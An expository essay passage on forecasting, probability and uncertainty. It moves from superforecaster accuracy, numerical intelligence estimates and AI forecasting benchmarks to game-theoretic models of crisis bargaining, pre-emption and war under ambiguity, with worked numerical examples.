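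The largest percentage increases in error exaggerate the harm from rounding, because superforecasters had so little error to begin with. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has an error score of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, roughly twelve times as much. The medians are a better guide, and they still show that rounding made superforecasters less accurate. Ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven categories, and on the typical question rounding slightly improved their most extreme forecasts. So only the best forecasters could reliably make very fine distinctions near 0% and 100%.

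These results are strong evidence against an analyst's claim that nobody can be more precise than "unlikely". They bear less directly on the sets of probabilities from the earlier sections. Knight's manufacturer, with his range from 0.2 to 0.7, doesn't round it to 0.45 and act on that, so the accuracy lost by rounding isn't a measure of what his method loses. But the best forecasters could make useful distinctions within bands about 14 points wide, so it is hard to maintain that the evidence about political events never supports a narrower range than that.

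### Friedman's case for numbers

In *War and Chance* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman uses the tournament data in a broader argument about foreign policy. He argues that nobody can support a policy without believing that its chances of success are good enough to make it worthwhile, so someone who thinks those chances are impossible to judge can't say that one policy is better than another. Friedman accepts that these judgments are subjective and that decision theory can't supply them. He thinks that if people are bad at making them, they have all the more reason to state them clearly and preserve whatever insight they have.

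His example of what happens otherwise is the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30%, but their report said that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success." The officer who wrote this meant it as a warning, but Kennedy took it as an endorsement, and after the invasion failed he wondered why nobody had warned him.

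In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, and the agency's deputy director said about 60%. Teams assigned to argue the sceptical side said 30% or 40%, and others said 70% or 80%. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and treated the odds as fifty-fifty. Friedman thinks he should have put the probability at about two thirds.

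Averaging the advisers' estimates of 95, 60, 35 and 75% gives 66%, which reproduces Friedman's figure, but whether an average is right depends on why the advisers disagreed. If they had drawn different conclusions from the same intelligence, averaging would cancel some of their errors. If each had held a separate piece of evidence that pointed to bin Laden, the combined evidence would have justified a probability higher than the average. For this reason, the Good Judgment Project's best method moved its averages closer to 0 or 100%. Someone choosing by the worst case would have used 30%. Obama couldn't tell from the advisers' numbers which of these methods to use, although he would have been no better off if all of them had said "probably".

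Friedman also separates probability from confidence, meaning how sound a basis someone has for the probability. Confidence in this sense is much like Keynes's weight of evidence. An adviser can report both, which answers the worry that a number alone hides ignorance.

Other critics fear that numbers will make guesses seem rigorous and make leaders reckless. Friedman reports experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, in which explicit probabilities made participants more cautious about putting lives at risk. A CIA analyst who writes as Charles Heard (2019) praised this evidence in a review but thought that Friedman neglected how rival departments, existing commitments and domestic politics shape government decisions. That is a fair point about how much numbers would change decisions, but it does not address whether the numbers are informative.

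### Kennedy's odds

According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy thought the chance of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even." His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was about 1%. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout by the engineer Martin Hellman, gives both estimates. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

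Kennedy seems to have meant what he said, since he told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. Ramsey would have counted that instruction as better evidence of Kennedy's credence than the number he gave.

Since the crisis ended peacefully, Bundy's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and Kennedy's gets between 0.11 and 0.25. But this is weak evidence that Bundy was right. His figure implied a 99% chance of peace and Kennedy's implied 50% to 67%, so the outcome was only 1.5 to 2 times as likely if Bundy was right. Someone who had considered the two men equally believable beforehand should afterwards have put the probability that Bundy was right at 60% to 66%. In a tournament, hundreds of further questions would have separated them, but the Cuban missile crisis was a single event.

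Later evidence about the Cuban missile crisis did more to discredit the low estimates of the risk of war than the peaceful outcome did to support them. In 2002 Americans learned that two Soviet submarines forced to the surface by US destroyers had carried nuclear torpedoes, and that their captains had considered firing them. The Soviets also had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba to use against an invasion, which several of Kennedy's advisers were urging. Hellman therefore discounts Bundy's and Dillon's estimates. He is right that their confidence rested partly on not knowing these things, but Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either when he gave his higher estimate.

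### Longer horizons and rarer events

Forecasters in Friedman and colleagues' data made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. IARPA had to word every question so that judges could later say what had happened, which excluded much that governments care about, such as whether a rival's intentions have changed. The questions also left out anything their writers didn't think of.

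Long-range forecasts are rarer, and when Open Philanthropy looked for a historical record, it found that many old ones were too vaguely worded to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses one small set of precise forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 all these forecasts had come due.

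In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057 (lower is better), and the specialists easily beat a rule that predicted no change. According to a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists would have given a higher probability to a random country that went nuclear within 25 years than to a random country that didn't about 97% of the time. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as forecasts reached further into the future. Knowledge of a subject sometimes helps a great deal over decades and sometimes doesn't help at all, and it would have been hard to say in 1997 which subjects it would help with.

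The evidence is thin. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. According to the follow-up, the questions may have been fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the specialists would have looked even better, but if there had been a nuclear war, their advantage would have disappeared.

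Tetlock's 1997 forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody can fully score these answers until 2097, but we can already check whether they are coherent. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% every year, independently of other years, should put the risk over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. If she says 1% for the century too, her answers are inconsistent whether or not anyone uses a nuclear weapon. This tests coherence in de Finetti's sense, but someone can pass it with an annual figure that is ten times too high.

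### AI forecasters

Researchers now give similar questions to AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares these systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), superforecasters still beat every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

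By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had scores too close to the superforecasters' to tell apart. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a difference that large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters.

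Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, has a stake in the result, but its objections are reasonable. *Not So Fast* notes that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps, and that if enough systems enter, one will do well by luck. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

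Researchers can also compare AI systems with superforecasters by asking the systems about events that have already happened. On 400 such questions, the system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) scored 71.0 on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect, against 70.9 for the superforecasters. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* questions such results because information about the outcome can leak into what the system reads.

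The pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) notes in *The copier line* that forecasters can see the current market price on the market questions. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and Dominus found none that beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Many systems may have done well by staying near it, so it is unclear how much of the forecasters' accuracy is their own. This criticism does not weaken the case for numerical forecasts, because the price is itself a probability for a one-off event.

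### What a good record covers

To check a forecaster's calibration, we group her judgments by the probability she gave. Her 70% group might hold an election, a ceasefire and a trade agreement, which have nothing else in common. Knight had already described grouping one man's decisions in this way, and the tournaments show that the method works much better than he could have known. Their results are consistent with his view, since he never denied that a person's judgment could have a track record. The results count more strongly against Keynes's 1937 claim that there is no basis for calculating the probability of a European war, though he was writing about events years ahead.

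A forecaster's record is hard to apply to a single event because her forecasts can be grouped in more than one way. Suppose she has said 70% a hundred times, and 70 of those events happened. Half of the forecasts were about elections, and 45 of those 50 events happened. The other half were about wars, and 25 happened. Her 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who wants to know about a war should read her 70% as an even chance. We can use her record to judge her next forecast only if the new question belongs with the earlier ones, and in a first crisis between two states, advisers disagree about whether it does.

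Some skill might carry over. The superforecasters were mostly not specialists, and they did well on subjects from pandemics to leadership changes. Part of their method was to find similar past cases. When IARPA asked in September 2011 whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year, good forecasters began at about 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The forecasters had lowered their estimates by then and scored badly, but an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The question was about a unique event, but it had a base rate. The first crisis has no obvious base rate, so forecasters would have less to base an estimate on.

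Forecasters in the tournament also saw their scores and could learn from them, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. A minister rarely finds out how accurate his estimates of the chance of war were, because he faces few crises and most end without war.

The Brier score is also poor at detecting the errors that matter most in the crisis, where standing firm is better than yielding only if the chance of war is below 1%. Suppose 2% of such crises end in war. An adviser who always says 2% will average 0.0196, and one who always says 0.5% will average 0.0198. The first would recommend yielding and the second standing firm, but their scores differ by about 1%. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would put them about 13% apart. But under either rule, distinguishing the advisers depends on wars occurring, and 300 crises would bring only about six.

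Someone without such a record can still use the method on part of the problem. Hellman estimates the yearly risk that a crisis over Cuba leads to the use of nuclear weapons by breaking it into steps. He counts three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis, or 6% a year. One of them did, which gives a 2% chance of a crisis each year. Three cases are very few, but people can argue about which events belong on the list. For the chance that a crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons, he has only the participants' opinions, from which he takes a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 0.2% to 1%. Using Bundy's estimate of 1% would have lowered the bottom of the range to 0.02%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the step that has never happened, and a good forecaster could improve the other estimates without narrowing the range for that one.

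## When the unknown is another agent

Hellman had only opinions about what two governments would do in a crisis over Cuba. There are few cases to learn from, and each government bases its choice on a guess about the other's, whereas the contents of an urn don't depend on what anyone expects to draw.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, quote Schelling's example of a burglary. An armed householder goes downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

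This chain of reasoning about each other can matter more than the facts it starts from. Suppose each man gets 10 if neither shoots, and 0 if he holds his fire and the other shoots. Shooting is worth between 3 and 11 to him, whatever the other does. Only he knows his own figure, but both men know that every figure in the range is equally likely. A man whose figure is above 10 will shoot even if he is sure the other won't. One man in eight has a figure that high, so each man seems to face a 12.5% chance that the other will shoot.

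But with that chance, holding fire is worth only 8.75, so everyone to whom shooting is worth more than that will shoot too, which raises the chance to 28%. Holding fire is then worth about 7.2, and 48% will shoot. That lowers the worth of holding fire to 5.2, and 72% will shoot. Holding fire is then worth 2.8, less than shooting is worth to anybody, so both men shoot. Each man knew the exact odds of meeting each kind of opponent, as he would know the odds of a draw from an urn of known contents, but that didn't give him the odds of what the opponent would do.

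### Types and a common prior

In papers from 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi gave Bayesians a way to handle this regress. He put everything a player privately knows into the player's *type*, such as the figure each man in the burglary keeps to himself. He also assumed a common prior, meaning that the players would hold the same credences if they had the same information. Each player learns his own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types are. An equilibrium is a plan for every type of every player in which no type could do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. In the burglary, the only equilibrium is for both men to shoot, whatever their figures.

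*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) applies this framework to states whose types describe their strength and costs of war. Suppose state A has a new weapon with a 0.5 chance of working, and there is an independent 0.5 chance that state B's defences have a flaw. If the weapon works and the defences have a flaw, A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war. If the weapon fails and the defences are sound, A's chance is 0.2. In the other two cases it is 0.5.

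A has tested its weapon and knows that it works, so it puts its chance of winning at (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. B has inspected its defences and knows they are sound, so it puts A's chance at (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Each side thinks it will probably win, although neither has made a mistake and both began with the same prior.

The common prior allows only disagreements of this kind. Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information should have the same credences. Keynes held a similar view, but Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage required only coherence, which lets two people with the same evidence disagree. In the first crisis, it is hard to see where a common prior would come from, because the two governments have no shared record to base one on. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) describes Harsanyi's framework as a way to handle risk, because it assumes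 the probabilities are available. The paper points out that the framework has no equilibrium for players who face ambiguity.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann showed in 1976 that if two people share a prior, and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

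To prove this, let *M* be what is common knowledge between the two people, Ann and Bob. Ann may have any of several pieces of private information compatible with *M*. Her credence, *a*, is common knowledge, so she would have reached *a* whichever piece she had. Her credence given *M* alone is an average of these identical credences, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, Bob's credence given *M* alone is his present credence, *b*. They share a prior, so their credences given *M* alone are the same, and therefore *a* = *b*.

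The two states can reach agreement by talking honestly. When A announces 0.65, B can tell that the weapon works. When B announces 0.35, A can tell that the defences are sound. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.5.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used these results to argue against a popular explanation of war, that both sides expect to win. He listed three ways this can happen. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, analyse a very complex world differently, or have private information. Under what he called "a strict but standard definition of rationality", only private information can make rational states disagree. He classed the effect of complexity as bounded rationality, meaning limited powers of reasoning. But Knight's manufacturer would disagree with his rivals because they analyse a complex world differently, and Fearon's definition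 rules out by assumption that reasonable people can disagree in this way.

Fearon also noticed that leaders don't behave as the common prior implies. If they did, they would often lower their estimate of their chance of winning when a rival refused to back down, since the rival might know something they didn't. He knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their opinion of how willing a rival is to fight.

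### Any prior, or the right one

A Bayesian can do without the common prior. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) considered a player who treats her opponent's choice like any other unknown event. She forms credences about what he will do, using anything she knows about him, and maximizes expected utility. She doesn't need a solution concept such as equilibrium to predict his choice.

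Some of game theory's main distinctions matter much less to a Bayesian player. Whether there are two players or ten, and whether or not one player's gain is another's loss, she needs only her credences about what the others will do. Whether the game is repeated matters more, because she can learn from earlier rounds.

Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignored important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the burglary, for example, a householder who gives the burglar a 12.5% chance of shooting is coherent, but he does not consider that the burglar is thinking about him.

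The objection only partly succeeds. Kadane and Larkey's player may use anything she knows, including that her opponent is rational, and she can follow the reasoning to its end. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that this information tells her which credences to have. In the burglary it does. But suppose shooting is worth exactly 6 to each man, and both know it. Then both holding fire is an equilibrium, and so is both shooting. Each man should hold his fire if he thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same, and knowing that the other is rational doesn't tell him whether the other is that likely to hold fire. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a later contribution to the debate, calls the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but maintains that the differences matter to anyone making a decision.

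### Equilibrium with sets of beliefs

Harsanyi, Kadane and Larkey all gave the player a single prior. The economist Bade expects people to show the usual dislike of unknown odds when they face a "new" game. Penalty kicks in football are a familiar game. The kicker and the goalkeeper each try to outguess the other, but their clubs keep records of where opponents have aimed and dived. So facing an opponent who tries to predict you doesn't always involve Knightian uncertainty. The first crisis is a new game in Bade's sense, since neither government has seen the other play.

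James Dow and Sergio Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, extended Nash equilibrium to players who don't fully trust their expectations. Suppose each man in the burglary expects the other to hold his fire, but gives that expectation a weight of only 1 − *u* and the remaining *u* to the worst that could happen. Holding fire is worth 10 × (1 − *u*), and shooting is worth 6. Both can hold their fire in equilibrium as long as *u* is no more than 0.4. If it is higher, the only equilibrium is for both to shoot.

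Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists no matter how averse to uncertainty the players are. They also show that a player may choose the act with the best worst case even when no probabilities she could assign to a rational opponent's actions would justify it. For instance, she might guard against an attack even though attacking would ruin her opponent whatever she did.

Dow and Werlang's other result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If two players know they will play twice, the usual argument is that both will defect in the second round whatever happens in the first, so they have no reason to cooperate in the first round either. Dow and Werlang show that this argument fails under Knightian uncertainty, because it relies on each player being sure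 of what the other will do.

A related problem arises when an opponent does something that a rational opponent never would. A player who was certain of his rationality gave that move a probability of zero, so she can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to expect next, just as the minister couldn't when a rival mounted a blockade. *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games* argues that she then faces genuine uncertainty, and that her attitude towards it is what matters.

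Marinacci (2000), in *Ambiguous games*, proves a general existence result for players with vague beliefs about what their opponents will do. Crespi and colleagues explain that these players can be pessimists, who emphasize the lower payoffs, or optimists, who emphasize the higher ones.

The worst-case rule often gives players too little guidance in dealing with one another. In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) imagines two people who want to meet on a street with four possible meeting places. Each prefers a place near their own starting point and doesn't know the other's. If one of them might go to either end of the street, the other can't be sure of meeting them anywhere. Every choice then has the same worst case, so the rule allows the second person to go somewhere the two are certain not to meet. By Nehama's formula, more than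 96% of all pairs of plans are equilibria. He breaks the ties by having players choose, among acts with equally good worst cases, the one with the best best case.

Crespi and colleagues remark that extreme worst-case reasoning can look paranoid, because it amounts to assuming that nature will act to harm the player. That criticism is fair when the unknown is the contents of an urn. But an enemy general may well be looking for the most damaging move, so the assumption is close to the truth in battle. It is only partly true in a crisis, because the rival wants a better deal but would also rather avoid a war.

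### Dividing a prize

Fearon's model of war includes both of those motives. Two states, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the cost of fighting is *c*_A for A and *c*_B for B. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. A prefers to settle if its share is more than *p* − *c*_A, and B prefers to settle if A's share is less than *p* + *c*_B. Every share between those limits is better than war for both. Such shares always exist because fighting destroys value that the two sides could have divided.

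Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the evidence supports any chance from 0.3 to 0.8 that A would win. The outcome depends on how the two sides deal with that range.

| How the two sides judge A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a prior of 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| A's prior is 0.8 and B's is 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | None |
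| Both follow the worst-case rule | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Both put a weight of 0.8 on their best case | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |

Two coherent Bayesians can therefore fight a war that both could have avoided, if each takes the end of the range that favours it. When both follow the worst-case rule, A bargains as though its chance of winning were 0.3, and B as though A's chance were 0.8, so many settlements are acceptable to both. If both are optimistic and each puts a weight of more than 0.7 on its best case, no settlement is acceptable to both. Whether a set of probabilities makes war more or less likely depends on how each side uses it.

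If A knows that B follows the worst-case rule, A can demand nearly 0.9 without provoking a fight. B would settle for little more than 0.1, even though fighting would be worth 0.35 to B at a chance of 0.55.

Bewley's rule, which favours the status quo, gives the same range of 0.2 to 0.9 if the two states start at peace. A will go to war over its share only if war is better under every probability in the set, which requires a share below 0.2. But if they are already fighting, war is the status quo, and this alone changes what they will accept. A will stop only for more than 0.7 of the prize, and B will stop only if A gets less than 0.4. No share meets both conditions, so the war continues.

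Fearon's argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that the states know this, even if their estimates of it differ. He concludes that rational states should know that some deal would be better for both than fighting. He is right, but they can know this without being able to find the deal. If A's true chance of victory is 0.3, both prefer a deal to fighting only when A's share is between 0.2 and 0.4. If it is 0.8, A's share must be between 0.7 and 0.9. No division is acceptable to both states in both cases.

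In 1904 the Russian government, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon explains the gap mainly by private information, since Japanese intelligence on Russian forces was excellent and few outsiders knew how good the reformed Japanese army was. Mere announcements would not have convinced the Russians, and revealing the war plan would have spoiled it.

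### An ultimatum to a rival with hidden costs

War can also happen when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning is 0.55, and that fighting would cost A 0.1. Fighting would cost B either nothing or 0.3, and only B knows which. War is then worth 0.45 to B if fighting costs B nothing and 0.15 if fighting costs B 0.3. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

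A can offer 0.45, which B will accept in either case, and keep 0.55. Or it can offer only 0.15. If the chance that B's cost is high is *q*, then A keeps 0.85 with probability *q* and otherwise gets a war worth 0.45, so the low offer is worth

0.85*q* + 0.45 × (1 − *q*) = 0.45 + 0.4*q*.

The low offer is worth more than the safe one, which is worth 0.55, when *q* is above 0.25. A Bayesian government with a credence of 0.35 values the low offer at 0.59, so it makes that offer even though it thinks the chance of war is 65%. A worst-case government that allows any *q* from 0.1 to 0.6 values the low offer at 0.49, so it makes the safe one.

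With more possible costs, A can adjust its demand more finely. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. If A demands 0.55 + *z*, B fights when its cost is below *z*, so the chance of war is *z*/0.3. A's expected payoff is

(*z*/0.3) × 0.45 + (1 − *z*/0.3) × (0.55 + *z*),

which is highest when *z* is 0.1. A therefore demands 0.65 and accepts a one in three chance of war. Fearon proves, for a wide range of priors over B's cost, that A will always run some risk of war if its own costs are low enough.

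A could ask B for its cost of fighting, but B would claim that it was zero whether or not this was true. Fearon shows that if B loses nothing by making such statements, A should make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A government can make its warnings more credible by doing something that it wouldn't do if it were bluffing, such as mobilizing its army, but this may make war more likely.

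The risk of war comes as much from the ultimatum as from A's ignorance. If a mediator proposed giving A 0.55 and B 0.45, A would accept, and so would B whatever its cost. Fey and Ramsay prove that when only the costs of war are in doubt, there is a procedure that always avoids it. They use the revelation principle, so they don't have to study procedures one by one. Under this principle, if a procedure achieves an outcome in equilibrium, another can achieve the same outcome by asking each side for its type and giving neither a reason to lie.

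Doubt about strength is harder to deal with, as the states with the new weapon and the sound defences show. If fighting costs each of them 0.1, each expects a war to be worth 0.55. In a procedure that never led to war, a weak state could always get a strong state's terms by claiming to be strong, so weak and strong states would have to expect the same share. But the two strong states would each insist on at least 0.55, and there is only 1 to divide. If fighting cost each side 0.15, both would accept 0.5. This agrees with Fey and Ramsay's finding that peace in such cases can depend on the total cost of war. They also find that no procedure removes the risk of war when states are uncertain about the value of war in general, as long as either side can resort to force.

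### Striking first

The worst-case government avoided war over the ultimatum because its certain option, the safe offer, was peaceful. In a case of pre-emption, the certain option may be to attack. Suppose two armed states each get 10 if both wait. A state that waits and is struck gets 0, and a state that strikes gets 6 whatever the other does.

If *c* is the chance that the other side waits, waiting is worth 10*c* and striking is worth 6, so waiting is better when *c* is above 0.6. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.75 values waiting at 7.5 and waits. A worst-case chooser who allows any probability from 0.5 to 0.95 values waiting at 5 and strikes. If both sides choose by the worst case, both strike and each gets 6, although each could have had 10 by waiting. Each side's suspicion of the other proves correct, and neither finds out that the other would have preferred to wait.

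The worst-case rule therefore favours acts whose results don't depend on the unknown probability, whether those acts are generous offers or surprise attacks, so it is not inherently peaceful or dangerous. A Bayesian would also strike if they put the chance that the other side would wait at 0.55, and would make the safe offer in the ultimatum if they put *q* at 0.2. A government that thinks it is being cautious needs to check which of its options has the certain result.

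Baliga and Sjöström's model shows when each case is likely to arise. Two states may each challenge the other's control of a territory, and only the state itself knows its cost of making a challenge. In some conditions a state becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, as in the burglary, so fear causes conflict. In others it becomes less aggressive, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve, so a lack of fear causes conflict. In the model, the first case arises when the cost of conflict is low and moving first gives a large advantage, provided that each extra piece of territory is worth less than the last. The second arises when the cost of conflict is very high.

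This fits the view of the Cold War as a series of chicken races, in which worst-case reasoning would have led both sides to back down. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, greater potential losses from conflict can make conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to give way and so challenges it more often. They warn that this result assumes a state that makes no challenge can always avoid conflict by conceding. If states fear surprise attacks that lead automatically to war, large potential losses can go with the fearful kind of rivalry.

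Fearon shows that pre-emption can be a danger even when both sides know all the odds. In the earlier example of dividing a prize, A's chance of winning is 0.55 and war costs each side 0.1. If A's chance rises to 0.6 when it strikes first and falls to 0.5 when B does, the shares for A that neither side would attack to change shrink from 0.45–0.65 to 0.5–0.6. If those chances are 0.7 and 0.4, no such share exists. Fearon doubts states have often been in this extreme position, because even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that somebody was bound to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly leave less room for a deal, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

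### Choosing the smallest possible loss

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, propose a different equilibrium. For each distribution in the set, a player works out how much each act would lose compared with the best act under that distribution. She then chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. In the pre-emption case, striking could lose as much as 3.5, because waiting is worth 9.5 and striking 6 if the other side's chance of waiting is 0.95. Waiting could lose at most 1, because it is worth 5 if that chance is 0.5. If she can't randomize, she waits.

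| Conflict and set of probabilities | Worst-case rule | Weight of 0.8 on the best case | Smallest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the prize (0.3 to 0.8) | Deals from 0.2 to 0.9 | No deal | Deals from 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Ultimatum (0.1 to 0.6) | Safe offer | Low offer | Low offer |
| Pre-emption (0.5 to 0.95) | Strike | Wait | Wait |

The smallest-loss rule gives the same answers here as a Bayesian would reach using the midpoint of the range. This always happens when there are only two acts and their values change in a straight line with the probability, but with more acts the two rules can differ. Optimism prevents a settlement when the states divide the prize, but it keeps the peace in the pre-emption case. Even someone who knew exactly which set of probabilities both governments held couldn't predict whether they would fight.

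Schlag and Zapechelnyuk argue that the worst-case rule gives implausible results in markets. For example, if two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, the rule leads them to shut down. In standard theory, two Bayesians who share a prior and differ only in what they have privately learned don't trade, because an offer to sell makes the buyer suspect that the goods are worth less than the price. Under Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's own smallest-loss rule, they may trade, because a buyer who always refused would sometimes miss a good bargain.

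### More doubt, more war?

A government can often reduce its doubts before it bargains, for instance by testing weapons or holding exercises. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to find out how strong it is, without its rival knowing whether it has done so. The rival then makes it a single offer. Both states are ordinary Bayesians, and their uncertainty is the width of a prior.

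Suppose the state thinks a war is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.15 to 0.55 to it, which averages 0.35. A rival who believes the state hasn't investigated will offer exactly 0.35, the least the state would accept. But this is also the offer that makes investigating most worthwhile. Half the time the state would discover that a war was worth more than 0.35, by 0.1 on average, so the information is worth 0.05. If the offer were 0.45, the state would find a reason to refuse only a quarter of the time, and would then gain 0.05 on average, so the information would be worth only 0.0125. Hard bargaining therefore gives the state a reason to acquire the private information that can lead to war.

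Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate. If the cost is very high, the state doesn't learn and there is peace. If it is low, the state always learns, and the rival allows for this in its offer. In between, the rival can't tell whether the state is informed, so it may make an offer that one kind of state would accept and the other would fight over.

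In their model, a wider prior usually makes war more likely, but not always. An uninformed state will reject a very low offer from its rival, while a state that has learned that war would be very costly for it may accept. More doubt can then lead to more learning and more peace, but only if the doubt is large and mostly about the state's own costs. Doubt about who would win always makes war more likely. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tchaouchev, which found that uncertainty about gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century increased conflict until battles showed everyone how well cannons worked.

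Another study found that conflict was less likely when the outcome of a war was harder to predict. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* summarizes 2016 research by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who measured how hard it would be to predict the outcome of a war that other states might join. Their measure is higher when power is spread more evenly among those states. As it rose from its 10th to its 90th percentile, with other factors held constant, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6% to 9.7%.

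According to the summary, this suggests that states dislike ambiguity, but the measure can't establish that because it describes how power is distributed, not how sure governments are of the odds. A Bayesian government that knew the odds exactly would also be more willing to start a war it was almost certain to win than one that could go either way. The study does suggest that doubt about the outcome can make states more careful, at least when the doubt comes from third parties whose plans neither side knows.

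There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The bargaining model makes this plausible, because if both governments could see that a demand would lead to war, they would have a reason to change it. Wars therefore tend to be ones that at least one side didn't expect. An adviser who bases her forecast on what both governments already know may estimate well how often such crises end in war, but have little idea which of them will.

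## Learning agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth

A government that deals with the same rival for decades builds up the record it lacked in their first crisis. Bayesian theorems show when such experience makes up for a badly chosen prior, which is a good reason not to worry too much about where a prior came from. But the theorems assume that the learner gave the truth some credence to begin with, which is hard to arrange when the learner is trying to understand another agent.

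### When different priors converge

Aumann's theorem on agreement concerned two people with the same prior and different information. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had already considered the reverse case, in which Ann and Bob have different priors but watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose Ann gives probability zero to every event that Bob does. Blackwell and Dubins proved that Ann can then be certain that Bob's predictions will converge with hers. If Ann's credences are the true probabilities, then Bob will learn to predict correctly, as long as he hasn't ruled out anything that might actually happen.

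The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the probabilities that Ann and Bob gave to the data so far. Under Blackwell and Dubins's condition, this ratio converges to a positive number. New data then hardly change it, so Ann and Bob must give nearly the same probability to whatever comes next.

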